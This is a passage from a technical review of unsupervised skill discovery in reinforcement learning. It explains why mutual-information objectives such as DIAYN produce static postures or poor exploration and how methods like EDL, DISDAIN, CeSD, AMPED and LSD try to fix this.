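Laskin and colleagues compared three agents on the two versions of Hopper. One used DIAYN, one used curiosity (a reward for transitions that the agent's model predicts badly), and one got a fixed reward of 1 at every step. None trained on the task reward for hopping, which served only as a test.

On Gym, the fixed-reward agent scored highest because it learned to stand and balance. DIAYN scored higher than curiosity. On the DeepMind version, DIAYN and the fixed-reward agent scored close to zero, and curiosity scored higher than both.

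Laskin and colleagues treat the hopping score as a rough measure of diverse behaviour, but an agent with a single behaviour got the highest score on Gym. The experiment shows that ending the episode when the robot falls teaches it to balance under almost any positive reward. A good score on Gym's Hopper is therefore poor evidence for a skill discovery method. The advantage of curiosity on the other Hopper was also tiny, since the best agent there scored only 3 out of a possible 1,000.

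*Can we hop in general?* (2024) trained 20 DIAYN skills on the DeepMind Hopper and compared them with the original Gym results. Pictures of eight of the final states show the robot contorted in different ways, whereas the Gym Hopper had learned to hop and dive.

Neither comparison changed only the termination rule, since the two Hoppers come from different libraries and differ in other ways. The rule also can't explain every moving skill, because HalfCheetah learned to run in both directions even though its episodes in Gym do not end when it falls. A robot that can hold several balanced postures could avoid termination and make its skills distinguishable to the discriminator without taking a step. Hopper probably has few such postures because it has only one leg.

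### Labels and learning algorithms

The type of label, discrete or continuous, does not seem to cause static skills. Sharma and colleagues got more varied paths from continuous labels than from discrete ones on Ant, but they used an x-y prior in both cases. Without one, Park and colleagues got postures from continuous labels on Ant, and their HalfCheetah skills became less useful with discrete labels. The frozen poses on the DeepMind Control Suite also came from DIAYN with discrete labels.

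The evidence on whether more skills help is less clear. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested a point agent on 25 goals spread evenly over its box, a controller did better when it had more skills to choose from. An agent with 50 skills also imitated recorded trajectories more closely than one with five. On Atari, however, Hansen and colleagues got lower scores from DIAYN with 50 skills than with five.

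Laskin and colleagues argue that DIAYN has too few labels for environments that allow many behaviours. In their method, CIC, labels with fewer than ten dimensions performed poorly and 64 dimensions worked best. But CIC also rewards exploration directly, so this result may not carry over to DIAYN. A jointed robot can also take many poses. With 12 joints and two distinguishable settings for each, there are 4,096 combinations. Even if the robot could hold only a small share of them, there would be enough to give each of a hundred labels its own pose.

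These experiments also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience. Achiam and colleagues used a simple policy gradient method, which learns only from new experience. Park and colleagues also used soft actor-critic, but for Ant and HalfCheetah they trained it only on the latest episodes.

*An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* (Mohamed, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) found that algorithms that learned only from new experience covered more states during skill learning, but those that reused old experience needed less data to learn later tasks. So the skills that cover the most states are not always the most useful starting point. The result also makes it unlikely that Ant stood still because Park and colleagues discarded old experience, since doing so tends to increase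 coverage. They also searched over six fixed weights for random actions and a version that adjusted itself, so they did not simply pick a bad weight.

Mohamed and colleagues got better results on later tasks by regularising the discriminator, which means restricting the functions it can learn. The discriminator's architecture and the choice of lower bound on mutual information mattered too, so two programs meant to maximise mutual information can differ considerably in how useful their skills are. Regularisation may not be enough to produce movement, though. Park and colleagues limited how quickly DIAYN's discriminator output could change with the state, and Ant still did not travel far.

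### Position as the only difference that counts

The x-y prior has the most direct effect on what a robot learns. With it, the discriminator cannot distinguish two postures in the same place, so the robot earns reward only if its skills take it to different places. Eysenbach and colleagues used a prior of this kind in one experiment, where Ant had to visit the corners of a square with four-metre sides. They gave the discriminator the ant's centre of mass, and the controller did better with the resulting skills than with those from unmodified DIAYN. Sharma and colleagues say that DIAYN needed the prior to produce competitive navigation skills in their comparison with DADS.

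The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance that location is what matters. Skills such as turning on the spot or flipping over earn no reward unless they also take the robot somewhere new. The same approach works for robot arms. Park and colleagues gave the discriminator only the state of the object on the table, so waving the arm in different ways earned no reward unless the object moved.

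Researchers who add the prior often also leave the robot's position out of the policy's input. Without direct information about where it is, the policy can't walk to a chosen spot and stop there, but it can still repeat a gait. How much leaving out the position contributes is unknown, because Park and colleagues compared DIAYN and DADS only with both changes or with neither. The two methods learned to walk only when they had both changes.

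Reports on DADS without the prior also disagree. Sharma and colleagues plotted the ant's paths for this version and reported that repeated runs of a skill were less consistent than with the prior, but they did not describe the ant as standing still. Park and colleagues found that the skills produced only postures. They trained for up to 25 times as many steps as Sharma and colleagues, and their unmodified version received the ant's position, which Sharma and colleagues usually withheld.

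The original DIAYN probably had no access to the ant's x and y position. Its observation had 111 values, which matches the 27 default positions and velocities plus 84 contact-force readings, leaving none for x and y. The discriminator could use the ant's speed, heading and posture, but no part of the reward depended directly on how far the ant had gone. This may be why DIAYN learned skills that moved the ant in arcs.

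### Results on four-legged robots

Static skills remain a problem in newer work. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* describes two common failures of the mutual information objective: skills in which the agent doesn't move, and skills that cover a lot of ground but can't be told apart.

One remedy is to limit the behaviours available to the robot. In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) combined DIAYN's reward with a reward for resembling recorded movements. The recordings, from a small four-legged robot called Solo 8, mixed six unlabelled behaviours, including crawling, trotting and leaping. A strange frozen pose would not resemble the recordings, so the researchers could let the discriminator use joint angles to tell gaits apart. They then ran the learned policy on the real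 robot without further training.

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, from February 2026, provides the clearest test of how the discriminator's input affects the learned skills. In its experiments, a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, learned 100 discrete skills. Three versions of the method used one discriminator, as in DIAYN, and differed only in that discriminator's input. A fourth split the full input among three discriminators and averaged their rewards.

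To measure coverage, the researchers ran each skill for 20 seconds and recorded the robot's velocity, its rate of turning and the direction of gravity relative to its body. They divided the range of each variable into 50 intervals, then calculated the share of intervals the skills reached, averaged over the variables.

| Discriminator input | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocity and rate of turning | 42.9% |
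| The same, plus the direction of gravity | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint positions and velocities | 22.2% |
| The full input, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

Giving a single discriminator the joint data cut coverage by more than half. The reward rose fastest in this version, but most of its skills stood still in different poses. The coverage measure somewhat understates how varied these skills are, because it ignores variety in the joints. All four versions were also penalised for motor torque, abrupt movements and collisions, which favours standing still. But the penalties were the same in every version, so they cannot explain why only one stopped moving.

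The version with three discriminators learned a range of gaits and speeds, and its skills also worked on a real A1 robot. Averaging the three discriminators' rewards limits how much reward a set of still poses can receive. With 100 labels, the maximum reward is log 100, or 4.61 nats. If every skill stands still, the discriminator for velocity and turning can do no better than chance and contributes nothing, so the average cannot exceed two thirds of the maximum, about 3.07 nats. With a single discriminator that takes the full input, the same poses could receive all 4.61 nats.

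## Why can skills that barely move earn a full score?

The formula for mutual information does not include the distance the agent travels, so a set of slightly different postures can score as well as a set of running directions, or better. Whether training produces such postures also depends on how easily the agent can learn each behaviour and how precisely it can repeat it.

### The formula contains no distances

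Suppose one changes the units of the state, or passes it through any other invertible function f. An observer who knows f(s) can work out s, so the change neither adds nor removes information about the label. Therefore H(Z|f(S)) = H(Z|S), and

I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z).

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* explains that skills often stay static because applying an invertible function to the states doesn't change their mutual information with the skills, I(S;Z). For example, if every position is divided by 1,000, skills that ended ten metres apart now end a centimetre apart, with the same mutual information. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues trace the problem to the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind I(S;Z), which compares two probabilities for the same state and never uses the distance between states.

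The identity matters only if the agent can produce the smaller behaviour, in which both positions and errors are divided by 1,000. An agent that stops within 10 centimetres of its usual end point would have to stop within a tenth of a millimetre to keep its score. This precision is more plausible in a simulator than on a real robot, because simulated physics is usually deterministic and the observations exact. Most of the variation then comes from the starting state and the policy's random actions.

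### Sixteen postures or sixteen directions

With 16 equally likely skill labels, I(S;Z) can't exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. A robot reaches this maximum if the label can be identified from every state it visits. That can be true whether the robot runs in a different direction for each label or only holds a slightly different posture, so once it reaches the maximum, moving further can't raise the score.

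Park and colleagues conclude that the objective has infinitely many optima and that training converges on the easiest, which is usually a set of simple, static skills. Eysenbach and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. *SCALAR* (2026) likewise describes discriminator objectives as saturating once the classifier separates the skills perfectly. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) adds a competitive game to the objective because mutual information alone does not favour meaningful behaviour over arbitrary but distinguishable motion.

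Still and moving skills can earn the same score, so training could settle on either holding a posture or running. It probably favours postures because they are easier to learn. A single torque can change a joint angle within a few steps, whereas walking requires coordinating several legs, and the agent gets no reward for searching for a gait it has not yet found.

DIAYN also gives a reward at every step, which favours skills that can be told apart early. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, and the reward is zero until the label becomes recognisable and 2.77 nats per step afterwards. Postures that take 5 steps to assume would earn an average of 2.70 nats per step, while walks that take 20 steps to diverge would earn 2.50.

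Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) provide some direct evidence in *Braxlines*, a toolkit for fast simulated training. They trained DIAYN with eight labels and gave the discriminator either the full state or only the robot's horizontal velocity. They then estimated how much information the velocity carried about the label, averaging over ten runs.

| Body | Discriminator received the full state | Discriminator received velocity only |
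|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.490 | 1.815 |
| Ant | 0.034 | 1.115 |
| Humanoid | 0.071 | 0.927 |

When the discriminator used the full state, Ant learned only slightly different poses. Gu and colleagues explain that some state variables respond more readily to the agent's actions than others, and that skills often differ first in whichever variable is easiest to change. The measure favours the velocity-only version because that version trained on velocity, which is also what the measure uses. But the full state includes velocity too, so both versions could have earned reward by moving at different velocities. HalfCheetah's velocity varied about as much in both versions, but it depended much less on the skill label when the discriminator had other variables to use.

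### When standing still scores higher

With a continuous label there is no fixed ceiling, and a still agent can win outright. Let z come from a standard normal distribution, and suppose that one state variable follows

s = a·z + noise,

where a sets how widely the skills spread and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Then

I(S;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²/σ²).

Only the ratio of spread to noise matters, so one can compare radians with metres. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

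| Behaviour | Spread | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a posture | 0.5 radians | 0.01 radians | 3.9 nats |
| Running | 10 metres | 1 metre | 2.3 nats |

Rewarding predictability often favours skills that barely move, but not always. In the forward form, a wider spread of states raises H(S), while more noise raises H(S|Z), which lowers the score. If running twice as far also doubles the noise, both entropies rise by log 2 and the score doesn't change. This happens when a robot sets off in slightly the wrong direction, because its error grows in proportion to the distance. If the errors at each step are independent, however, the noise grows only with the square root of the distance, so running further raises the score. A running robot's heading may also identify its skill more precisely than its position does.

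The size of the advantage also depends on the discriminator. Park and colleagues fixed its variance at 1, which in the example gives the posture a score of 0.4998 nats and the run 0.4950, a gap of 0.005 nats instead of 1.6. Once both kinds of skill are easy to decode, this discriminator gives very little extra reward for precision. Ease of learning is therefore a more likely explanation for the postures in their experiments than the extra precision of standing still.

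A discriminator that learns its own variance can reward precision much more strongly. Choi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a point agent that moved along two axes, one of them disturbed by random wind. The label was a target state, and the discriminator learned only how much error to allow on each axis. It settled on an error scale of 0.37 for the calm axis and 1.65 for the windy one, so missing the target on the calm axis reduced the reward more. In a version with ten axes, the agent learned to hit targets along the calm axis faster than an agent with a fixed error scale did. Ignoring wind is useful, but on a walking robot the same mechanism could reward precise joint angles more than reaching the right destination.

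### Would random actions push the skills apart?

Eysenbach and colleagues expected DIAYN's bonus for random actions to spread out skills that would otherwise differ only slightly. This works only if the actions are random enough to make neighbouring skills hard to tell apart.

Suppose each of four joints has two settings 0.5 radians apart, which gives 16 postures, and each joint angle has independent normal noise. A short calculation then gives the mutual information between the joint angles and the skill label.

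| Noise in each joint (radians) | Information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 2.70 |
| 0.125 | 2.53 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 |

The agent can increase the noise tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 radians, and lose less than 0.1 nats, so it can act quite randomly and still keep its postures. At 0.25 radians the postures blur badly, but the agent can fix this without walking, by bending its joints further or using more of them.

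The agent can also act less randomly. If the noise in the joints is proportional to the noise in the actions, halving the joint noise from 0.25 to 0.125 radians reduces the entropy bonus by 0.1 × 4 × log 2, or 0.28 nats per step, at DIAYN's usual weight of 0.1. The information rises by about 1.2 nats, which more than makes up for the loss.

The experiments modestly support the entropy bonus. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 skills on HalfCheetah, the action entropy soon levelled off while the skills kept getting easier to distinguish. In their imitation tests, skills trained with a smaller bonus matched the recorded trajectories slightly less well. Neither result shows that the bonus makes a robot travel. Park and colleagues tuned the bonus's weight, and Ant still learned postures.

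### More labels, smoother discriminators and coarser observations

Adding labels might force the agent to move once it runs out of postures, but a jointed robot has so many postures that the labels may become too hard to learn first. Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN for 10 million steps with different numbers of labels and measured the discriminator's accuracy.

| Labels | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
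|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 81% | 92% |
| 50 | 83% | 52% | 55% |
| 200 | 80% | 11% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.5% | 10% |

The low accuracies could reflect difficulty in training rather than a lack of distinguishable behaviours. Choi and colleagues also tried relabelling stored episodes with the label that the discriminator inferred from the final state, so that the policy could learn from whatever skill it had performed. With 1,000 labels, this raised accuracy on Humanoid from 10% to 76%. Much of the difficulty on Humanoid therefore lay in training. On Ant, accuracy rose only to 3%.

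Another possible remedy is to make the discriminator smoother. Spectral normalisation does this by rescaling the network's weights to limit how quickly its output can change with its input. Choi and colleagues argue that without this limit, the discriminator can overfit to the nearly random behaviour of an untrained policy. On a point agent with 20 skills, the unrestricted discriminator divided the floor into jagged regions. Spectral normalisation made the regions smoother and raised accuracy from 91% to 96%, but with 50 skills accuracy fell from 83% to 78%.

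With a smooth discriminator, skills need only a limited distance between them to score well. If the discriminator's log-odds between two skills can change by at most 1 per unit of distance in the state, then skills 2 units apart, on opposite sides of the boundary, can each earn up to 0.38 nats. At 10 units the limit is 0.686 nats, and the maximum at any distance is 0.693. Differences in joint angles count towards this distance just as position does, so the agent can reach nearly the full score without travelling.

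This fits Park and colleagues' finding that Ant still covered little ground after they added spectral normalisation to DIAYN. Choi and colleagues got mixed results from spectral normalisation when they used five-dimensional continuous labels and a learned variance. On HalfCheetah, it reduced both the error in recovering the label and the error in matching target velocities. On Ant, the label error fell from 0.43 to 0.09, but the velocity error rose from 0.31 to 0.93, so making labels easier to recover does not guarantee better control of movement.

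Coarser observations can change which skills score well, because discarding information can lower I(S;Z). Rounding the joint angles removes small differences between postures but leaves large ones. Removing the angles altogether, as the x-y prior and Gu and colleagues' velocity-only discriminator do, has a stronger effect, because skills that differ only in those angles then earn nothing.

### Three different failures

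Researchers often discuss static skills together with two other failures, but the three have different causes and scores. The table assumes 16 equally likely labels and a perfect discriminator.

| Failure | Example | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Static skills | Sixteen postures held on the spot | 2.77 nats |
| Skills that differ in an irrelevant detail | Sixteen arm movements that never touch the object | 2.77 nats |
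| Labels that share a behaviour | Eight walking directions, each used by two labels | 2.08 nats |

Skills can involve plenty of movement and still differ only in an irrelevant detail. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* gives an example from FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm can push an object across a table. DIAYN learned to move the gripper along different paths but not to push the object. LSD, which Park and colleagues designed to reward distance, did the same because moving the arm alone changes the state a great deal. A measure of distance travelled would not detect this failure unless it tracked the object. What counts as irrelevant also depends on the later task, since varied arm movements would be useful for reaching.

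Mutual information falls when labels share a behaviour, and it reaches zero if every label produces the same one. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this extreme case "skill collapse" and describes it as a common result of training skills only on a team's task reward. Earlier work countered it by adding mutual information to the objective. The paper's method goes further, because mutual information does not favour skills that coordinate well with a partner.

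Rewarding distance can even encourage the agent to behave the same way under different labels. Park and colleagues show that this can happen in LSD when each discrete label is a list with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. These lists don't average to zero, so the agent could run to the same distant state under every label and still earn a positive average reward. They prevented this by replacing the zeros with −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of labels, which makes the lists average to zero.

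## Why do agents in training keep to states they already know?

An agent can earn a full score with skills that barely move it, and once it has enough of them, going further adds nothing. But agents also stay near the start when going further would raise their score. Strouse and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms with 104 states, using 128 skill labels and a reward that depended only on where each skill ended. A high score therefore required skills that ended in all four rooms, but the agent barely left the first. It learned fewer than 30 distinguishable skills out of a possible 103 (less than 3.40 of the available 4.63 nats). Since exploring would have raised the score here, the cause must be the learning process.

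### Familiar states earn more than new ones

Campos and colleagues explain the problem by comparing the rewards for familiar and unseen states. They assume N equally likely skill labels and perfect knowledge of how often each skill currently visits each state. In the reverse form, the reward is

r = log p(z|s) + log N.

If only skill z visits a state, p(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log N. If no skill has visited the state, p(z|s) is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume that every skill is then equally likely, so the reward is log(1/N) + log N = 0.

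The forward form gives the same two values, as it must when the models are perfect. Its reward is the log of the ratio between skill z's density and the average density over all skills. In a state that only skill z visits, this ratio is N, the number of skills. In an unseen state, it is 1 if every skill's density has the same tiny value there. With ten skills, the agent receives 2.30 nats in a familiar state that fully identifies the skill and nothing in a new one.

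The reward for new states depends on the assumption that the discriminator gives every skill equal probability. If the discriminator had an extra "background" class for states that belong to no skill, and assigned a new state entirely to that class, the reward would be minus infinity. A real network would stop short of that. If it assigned 99.9% to the background and split the rest evenly among ten skills, the reward would be log 0.0001 + log 10, or −6.91 nats.

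This disadvantage is temporary, because a new state also yields a reward of log N once one skill has visited it repeatedly and the discriminator has learned to associate the two. Until then, each visit trains the policy to avoid the state. With a reward at every step, a skill that spends 20 of its 50 steps in unfamiliar states loses 46 of a possible 115 nats. If the skill was already easy to recognise, no later gain offsets this loss.

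A new state earns zero reward, and so does a familiar state that all ten skills visit equally. At the start of training, the skills overlap everywhere, so an agent loses no reward by visiting new states. As the skills separate, the best familiar states earn more than zero, and the agent gives up that reward when it visits a new state instead. This may be why agents commit so early to places that the untrained policy happened to reach.

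Strouse and colleagues call the problem "pessimistic exploration". A discriminator's predictions can be uncertain either because several skills visit the same state or because it has been trained on too little data from that state. The agent should avoid the first case and seek out the second, but the reward is low in both.

### Ten skills in a maze

Campos and colleagues trained agents to learn ten skills in continuous mazes. The agent knows its position but can't see the walls, and it moves up to 0.95 units along each axis per step, in episodes of 50 steps. In the 10 × 10 maze with narrow openings, the forward and reverse agents both kept mostly to the first room, although 50 steps are enough to cross the maze several times. They visited no more states than a policy with random weights, and training had only sorted the random policy's movements into ten recognisable groups.

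This experiment is weaker evidence than the four-room grid, because ten skills can fit in one room and still score log 10. The calculation also doesn't describe these agents exactly, because their imperfect models extrapolated high rewards to rooms the agents never reached.

A second maze is a corridor 12 units long and 1 unit wide. The forward and reverse agents learned completely different skills when they started towards the left end rather than in the centre, even though they could reach the whole corridor from both positions.

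### Exploring before learning skills

Campos and colleagues' own method, EDL (Explore, Discover and Learn), separates exploration from skill learning. It has three stages:

1. Collect states from all over the environment, ideally in equal proportions. They can come from an exploration algorithm, a dataset or an oracle that supplies valid states on request.
2. Train an autoencoder that compresses each state into one of ten codes and then reconstructs it. Each code becomes a skill label, and the decoder provides q(s|z), a normal distribution centred on a typical state for that label.
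3. Train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), which no longer changes as the agent learns.

Fixing the distribution of states in advance makes H(S) a constant, so the agent can raise the mutual information only by making each skill's states more predictable. In effect, each skill learns to reach a target chosen in the second stage.

In a 5 × 5 maze, the forward and reverse agents never reached the right-hand side. EDL's skills spread over the whole maze, both with an oracle and with State Marginal Matching, an algorithm that trains several exploration policies to visit all states equally often. In the corridor, EDL learned nearly the same skills from both starting positions.

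State Marginal Matching failed in the maze with narrow openings, so Campos and colleagues used the oracle there. EDL's skills then reached the other rooms, but only with help from Sibling Rivalry, a technique for escaping local optima. They needed this help because the reward depends on straight-line distance to the target and ignores walls, so a skill can get stuck against a wall between it and its target. In the hardest maze, then, EDL showed that an agent can learn distant skills once someone has supplied the distant states, but not how to find those states.

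*Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for an oracle by merging the three stages. Its method, DiMS, keeps training its autoencoder on the states the agent currently visits. It also adds a bonus from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The agent receives the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states, as a reward. The weight on this bonus shrinks during training, so the agent explores first and specialises later.

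After a million steps in the maze with narrow openings, DiMS had skills that reliably reached the two hard-to-access upper rooms. When Ma and colleagues split training back into separate stages, performance on later tasks fell, particularly for a robot arm. They suggest that the states collected in advance no longer matched the ones the policy visited.

### A bonus for disagreement

DISDAIN, the method of Strouse and colleagues, tries to tell the discriminator's two kinds of uncertainty apart. It trains several discriminators from different random weights and adds a bonus for states where they disagree:

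bonus = H[ average of the qᵢ(z|s) ] − average of the H[ qᵢ(z|s) ].

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a state that both skills visit often, each discriminator learns to assign 50% to each skill. The average of their predictions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each individual prediction, so the bonus is zero. In an unfamiliar state, one discriminator might assign 90% to the first skill and the other 90% to the second. The average still has an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the bonus is 0.37. The bonus shrinks as the discriminators train on more data and their predictions converge.

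On the four-room grid, DISDAIN roughly tripled the number of skills learned, and its best runs reached about 90. A simpler bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times a skill has ended in that state, worked about as well, so disagreement has no clear advantage over counting in a small grid. Both bonuses also slowed learning and made it more variable. But the extra skills helped agents reach goals. Strouse and colleagues picked a goal state and ran the skill to which the discriminator gave the highest probability of having led there, and agents with more skills reached more of the goals.

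Counting is impractical in Atari games because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Strouse and colleagues therefore compared DISDAIN with RND on 57 games, using 64 labels and skills that lasted 20 steps. They also tested an ensemble of discriminators without the bonus. The table shows the number of games in which each version learned more skills than the basic method.

| Version | Any gain | Gain of more than 5 skills | Gain of more than 10 skills |
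|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Ensemble without the bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

DISDAIN helped in nearly every game, but in 34 of the 52 games the gain was five skills or fewer. RND did no better than chance, and it reduced the number of skills once its bonus was about as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues point out that RND's designers intended it for task rewards that stay fixed, whereas a discriminator's reward keeps changing. DiMS benefited from RND, perhaps because DiMS phases the bonus out.

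Learning more skills did not always lead agents to visit more positions. Strouse and colleagues could track the game character's position in six games. Within an episode, agents trained with DISDAIN visited clearly more positions than the other versions in two of these games, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as many in the other four.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the first skills to reach a new area use up a bonus like DISDAIN's, so the others, still crowded near the start, get no reward for following. The bonus is partly meant to fade, because a skill that settles in the new area should by then be earning log N from the discriminator. On the four-room grid, the bonus lasted long enough for about 90 skills. The objection is stronger in large environments, where a skill may have to cross a lot of familiar ground before it finds anything new.

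### A bonus for spreading out

Another approach directly rewards the entropy of the states the agent visits. In a sparsely visited region, a state's nearest neighbours among the agent's stored states are far away, so the distance to them estimates how rare the state is. In d dimensions, −log p(s) is roughly d times the log of that distance, plus a constant. An agent rewarded for this distance tends to spread out, whether or not it has skills.

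*APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) combines this reward with VISR. Liu and Abbeel's earlier exploration method, APT, used the distance reward alone and measured distances in a learned low-dimensional representation. APS estimates H(S) the same way and adds VISR's reward, φ(s)·z, to make the states depend on the label.

"APS: Active Pretraining with Successor Features" motivates combining VISR and APT with two grid worlds in which the agent had to fetch keys to open passages on the way to a target. With one key and one passage, VISR succeeded more often than APT, possibly because successor features adapt quickly to a new reward. With two of each, APT did much better, because VISR had not explored enough. On 57 Atari games, APS reached about three times the median score of DQN, though it trained with the game's reward for 100,000 steps and DQN for 10 million.

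APS did not do as well on simulated robots. The usual test for these methods is the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), the 12 Walker, Quadruped and robot-arm tasks on which DIAYN had mixed results. A method's score is a percentage of an expert's, averaged over the middle half of all runs. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, APS scored 43.6% and APT scored 67.7%, so adding skills to the exploration method lowered its score.

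CIC, the method of Laskin and colleagues, also rewards distance to nearest neighbours, but compares transitions instead of single states. It measures the distances in an embedding from its contrastive model, which matches transitions with labels. On URLB it scored 79% higher than APS and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the next best method in that comparison.

The paper is unclear about whether the contrastive score is also part of the reward. The main text recommends rewarding entropy alone, but a diagram's caption describes adding the two together. The difference matters because the entropy reward does not compare the transition with the label, so a policy trained on that reward alone could ignore its label and still score well by visiting a wide range of states.

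In *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained DIAYN, DADS and CIC in a maze, with ten discrete labels each. DIAYN and DADS learned distinct skills but left much of the maze unvisited. CIC covered the most ground, but the paths of its skills were too mixed to tell apart. Its states had the highest entropy of any method but much lower mutual information with the labels than the other methods. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CIC, which Laskin and colleagues designed for continuous labels with many dimensions. Still, it suggests that an agent can explore a whole maze without learning skills that a controller could choose between.

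### Covering more ground while keeping skills distinct

The two aims are compatible in principle. Suppose the environment has M states, divided equally among n skills, and each skill visits its own states equally often. Each skill's entropy is log(M/n), and the entropy of all the skills together is

log(M/n) + log n = log M,

the maximum possible. The mutual information is also at its maximum, log n. Bai and colleagues prove the entropy part of this result and build their method, CeSD, around it. The conflict arises on the way there, because skills that expand into new territory run into each other.

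CeSD groups the visited states into as many clusters as there are skills. Each skill has its own value network and earns the nearest-neighbour reward only within its own cluster. A second reward discourages each skill from entering the others' clusters. In the maze, when this second reward had a weight of 0.1, the skills' paths were as mixed as CIC's. At weights of 1 to 2, the skills were distinct and still covered the maze. From 10 upwards, the second reward dominated and could hinder exploration.

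SD3, the method in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, rewards each skill for staying away from other skills and adds a novelty bonus. With a bonus weight of 0 or 0.02, the skills were distinct but did not fully explore a maze. At 0.08 they explored it, but repeated runs of the same skill ended in scattered places. A weight of 0.04 gave a reasonable balance between exploration and consistency.

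SD3's bonus also keeps one skill's exploration from reducing another's reward. In a small environment, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/N(s,z), where N(s,z) is the number of times skill z has visited state s. Skill 5 therefore still gets a large bonus in a room it has rarely visited, even if skill 3 has explored that room thoroughly.

The method also softens the penalty for sharing states by multiplying the current skill's density by a factor λ in both the numerator and the denominator of the forward reward. When λ is 1, the objective is exactly the mutual information. With ten skills and λ = 2, the reward for a state that all the skills visit equally often is log(20/11), or 0.60 nats, instead of zero, while the maximum remains 2.30. On the Quadruped tasks, λ = 1 gave poor results, while values from 1.5 to 3 worked better and about equally well.

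SD3 scored slightly higher than CIC on URLB, 77.4% to 75.2%. With random noise added during pretraining, SD3 kept 86% of its normal score on the Walker and Quadruped tasks, while CIC kept 72%. Random noise increases the distances between states, so a method that rewards those distances can end up rewarding noise.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AMPED*, directly measured the conflict between the exploration and diversity rewards. They computed the policy update that would increase each reward, then checked how often the two updates pointed in opposing directions (had a negative inner product). This happened for 99.97% of samples on both Walker and Quadruped, and for 78% on the robot arm. These percentages do not measure how strongly the updates opposed each other, since a slightly negative inner product counts as much as a strongly negative one.

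When the exploration and diversity updates conflict, AMPED removes the part of one that opposes the other before adding them. For example, if the exploration update is (1, 0) and the diversity update is (−0.5, 1), their sum is (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on exploration. If AMPED first removes the −0.5 from the diversity update, the sum is (1, 1). It chooses at random which update to adjust each time.

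Cho and colleagues removed one part of AMPED at a time and measured the change in the total score on each body's four tasks. The exploration reward combines random network distillation (RND) with a nearest-neighbour bonus, and the diversity reward is contrastive. A separate network, the selector, learns during fine-tuning which skill to use at each step.

| Part removed | Walker | Quadruped | Robot arm |
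|---|---|---|---|
| RND bonus | −21.1% | −16.2% | +0.9% |
| Diversity reward | −5.7% | −2.4% | −16.5% |
| Adjustment of opposing updates | −4.3% | −9.3% | −26.5% |
| Skill selector | +0.5% | −6.2% | −4.5% |

Exploration mattered most for the walking robots, while the diversity reward and the adjustment mattered most for the arm. The updates opposed each other least often on the arm, so the frequency of conflict does not reliably predict how much the adjustment helps.

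Benchmark scores for the balanced methods are inconsistent across papers. Bai and colleagues reported 91.1% for CeSD on URLB, compared with 75.2% for CIC. When Cho and colleagues reran the methods, CeSD scored below CIC, as did ComSD, a method by Xin Liu and colleagues that also combines exploration and diversity rewards. ComSD had come close to full coverage in a maze with six skills, but AMPED beat it by 35% on URLB. In a comparison that included CeSD, Ma and colleagues also found CIC to be the closest rival to DiMS.

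Differences in fine-tuning may explain some of this. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a single randomly chosen skill, while Cho and colleagues switched to a new random skill every 50 steps. In the rerun, APT, which has no skills, also beat both CeSD and ComSD, so a high URLB score can come from broad exploration alone.

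## What changes when distance is built into the objective?

Exploration bonuses add a second reward for visiting more states, and this reward often conflicts with the one for distinct skills. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD, 2022) uses a single reward, which the agent can increase only by moving further in the direction its skill label specifies. Two later methods, CSD and METRA, keep this reward but measure distance differently.

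### From VIC to LSD

Park and colleagues derived LSD from VIC, which rewards the agent when the first and last states of an episode reveal the skill label. For continuous labels, they write VIC's discriminator as a normal distribution with unit variance, centred on a guess at the label. They take the guess to be

Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0),

where φ is a learned state representation with as many dimensions as the label. Up to a constant, the objective is then the average of

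−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The first term is large when Δ is long and points the same way as z. The second term penalises a long Δ. The last term depends only on the labels, so training cannot change its average. The total is highest when Δ equals z.

This objective does not limit how much φ can magnify a small difference between states. If two skills end in states where one joint angle differs by 0.01 radians, φ can multiply that difference by 100 or 1,000 until it matches the labels, and the agent gets its full score while staying in place.

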